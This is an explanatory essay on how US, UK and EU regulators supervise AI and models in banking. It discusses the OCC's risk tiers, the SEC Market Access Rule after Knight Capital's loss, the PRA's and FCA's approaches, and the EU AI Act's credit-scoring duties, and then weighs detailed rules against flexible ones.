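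Examiners can place each use of AI in one of four tiers. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists seven factors that determine the tier, including whether the bank can reverse a decision and how much the system does by itself. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. If the imaginary bank let a language model recommend loans to its officers, that use would probably be in the second tier, and it would move to the top tier if the bank removed the officers from the decision.

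The OCC also looks at whether human review is meaningful. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) cites an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, which says that a person who just clicks "approve" does not count and that reviewers need the skill, information and authority to reject the system's proposals. Steptoe adds that a single validation may not be enough if a supplier can change the system after the bank has tested it.

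None of this binds banks, and Steptoe notes that the OCC does not expect them to use the framework to assess themselves. Examiners' questions can still influence a bank, however. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026), based on reporting by Reuters, says that the three federal agencies had already been asking banks what limits they place on AI agents and how they would shut the agents down.

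### The rule Knight Capital broke

The SEC regulates brokers more strictly. In November 2010 it adopted the Market Access Rule, set out in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). The rule applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, whether they trade for customers or for themselves.

A broker must have controls that limit its financial risk and help stop mistaken orders. According to a summary on the legal website JD Supra, the controls must be automatic and act before a trade takes place, so a person watching a screen is not enough. The rule covers orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or look like duplicates. It does not depend on what kind of software produced the order, so it would apply equally to a program that follows fixed instructions and to an AI agent.

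Most of the rule applied from 14 July 2011. The SEC (2011) extended the deadline for the requirement on credit and capital limits to 30 November so that brokers had more time to develop and test their controls. Knight's loss on 1 August 2012 came eight months after that deadline. Its $2 million limit was close to what the rule required, except that it could not block an order.

The rule lets each broker choose its own limits, provided its controls are "reasonably designed". This makes sense because a $2 million position is large for one firm and trivial for another. But it also means a regulator has to examine a broker's systems to find out whether the controls work.

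### General duties in the United Kingdom

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks, has its own model risk principles, SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The PRA expects banks to list their models, rank them by risk, test them, have independent people validate them, and make a senior manager responsible for the whole process. It also expects banks to document and review the adjustments people make to a model's results, which would cover overrides like those that made CDO ratings more generous.

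The PRA's approach is broader than the new American guidance in that it asks banks to consider applying the same standards to complex rule-based methods that affect important decisions, even if these are not strictly models. A British bank with a scoring rule like Bank of America's would have to consider whether to validate it. But SS1/23 applies only to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold, which leaves out many smaller lenders.

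The FCA thinks its existing rules are enough for AI. Its Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and a separate regime makes named senior managers accountable for their areas. If a chatbot misleads a borrower about a fee, the firm may have broken these rules whatever software it used. The rules don't specify how many unusual questions the firm should try on the chatbot before launch.

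In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. It said this exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. The committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how its consumer rules apply to AI and what senior managers must do to meet their responsibilities. It also wanted the Bank and the FCA to run stress tests designed for AI.

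The FCA's examples of good and poor practice, published in October, partly meet the first request. They do not replace the stress tests, which could examine what happens if many firms' systems react to a shock in the same way, as the share-trading funds did in August 2007. No single firm can test this alone.

The FCA supports firms in its AI Live Testing programme during their trials and can see problems before a full launch. However, the programme is voluntary, and the firms that apply may be the ones that would have tested carefully anyway.

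### Credit scoring under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. The duties for such systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties cover personal loans but not loans to companies, and they exempt systems that detect financial fraud. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people.

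Before launch, the company that develops a system must assess its risks, check that the data are suitable and test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. Choosing them in advance makes it harder to lower the standard after a disappointing result. The developer must also write technical documentation and design the system to keep logs. A bank that builds its own credit model has both the developer's duties and the user's.

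After launch, the developer must keep monitoring how the system performs. A bank that uses it must follow the instructions, monitor it and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Before using the system, the bank must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

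The Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system. Developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of this bias, override its output and stop it. Awareness is the weakest of these safeguards, since even the trained doctors in the Pakistani experiment did worse when the advice was wrong. Being able to override the system is more useful, provided that most overrides are right.

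The Act has two gaps that matter for rare conditions. It does not specifically require a lender to test a credit model on a recession, so a developer could choose measures that cover only ordinary years. Developers of credit-scoring systems also assess their own compliance before launch and do not need outside approval.

### Would more detailed rules help?

Competition gives the best argument for detailed rules. In the earlier example of two rival banks, each gained $2 million by skipping the tests, whatever the other did. A rule that makes both of them test removes the problem, provided that

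chance of being caught × fine > $2 million.

To deter a bank from skipping a test, a fine must exceed $20 million if examiners catch one offender in ten. If regulators act only after a disaster, and 2 per cent of untested launches end in one, the fine must exceed $100 million, far more than the $12 million Knight paid. Guidance that carries no penalty of its own changes this calculation only if a bank fears that supervisors will treat the missing test as an unsafe practice.

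Flexible rules can save a lot of work. Suppose a bank has 400 models and spends ten days a year reviewing each one. That takes 4,000 days, or about 18 full-time employees. If only 40 of the models could cause a large loss, the bank could spend 30 days on each of those and two days on each of the others. The total would fall to 1,920 days, even though these 40 models would get three times as much review. A rule that required ten days for every model would encourage box-ticking on the other 360.

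Detailed rules can also slow useful changes. After the 2021 request for information, *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models* reported that some in the industry worried new rules would hold back promising methods for credit decisions. The FDIC wants its examiners to distinguish unsafe adoption from controlled experiments, according to FedScoop. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some tools for keeping these systems safe.

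This flexibility works only if the bank correctly judges which models are dangerous. Wells Fargo's fee calculation would have looked like one of the 360 minor models, yet hundreds of customers lost their homes after it led the bank to wrongly deny them help. Managers under pressure also have a reason to classify a model as minor, because they can then launch it sooner.

The documented failures do not clearly favour either side. Knight broke a binding and fairly specific rule. JPMorgan's reviewers approved its model despite recent guidance that warned about both spreadsheets and convenient results. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, but this precise rule did not make Capital One test its reporting software, and a coding mistake hid thousands of these transactions.

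Bank of America's case is better evidence against flexible rules. The law required the bank to report suspicious transactions but let it decide which alerts to investigate, and it kept a threshold that its own tests had shown was too high. A rule would have removed that choice if it had required the bank to lower the threshold when, say, 10 per cent of the cases just below it needed a report. But the OCC's more specific order of 2024 did not fix the problem quickly either.

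These cases show that even a specific rule may achieve little if nobody checks compliance until after the loss. They include only firms that failed, so they can't show how much good the rules have done. If another broker avoided a loss like Knight's because the Market Access Rule led it to connect its position limit to its router, no enforcement order would mention it.

A specific testing requirement seems worthwhile for rare but foreseeable conditions, such as a recession. An examiner can easily check whether a bank tested its loan model on data from the last recession, and the bank cannot argue that a recession was unimaginable. Regulators cannot write tests in advance for conditions they do not foresee, so they have to rely on broader duties and on limits that work whatever causes the problem.

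Both approaches need examiners who can object before money is lost. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has asked federal regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports her warning that these policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks. Her concern was mainly cyberattacks, but the same limits could affect an examiner who finds an untested loan model in a good year, when there are no losses to cite as evidence.
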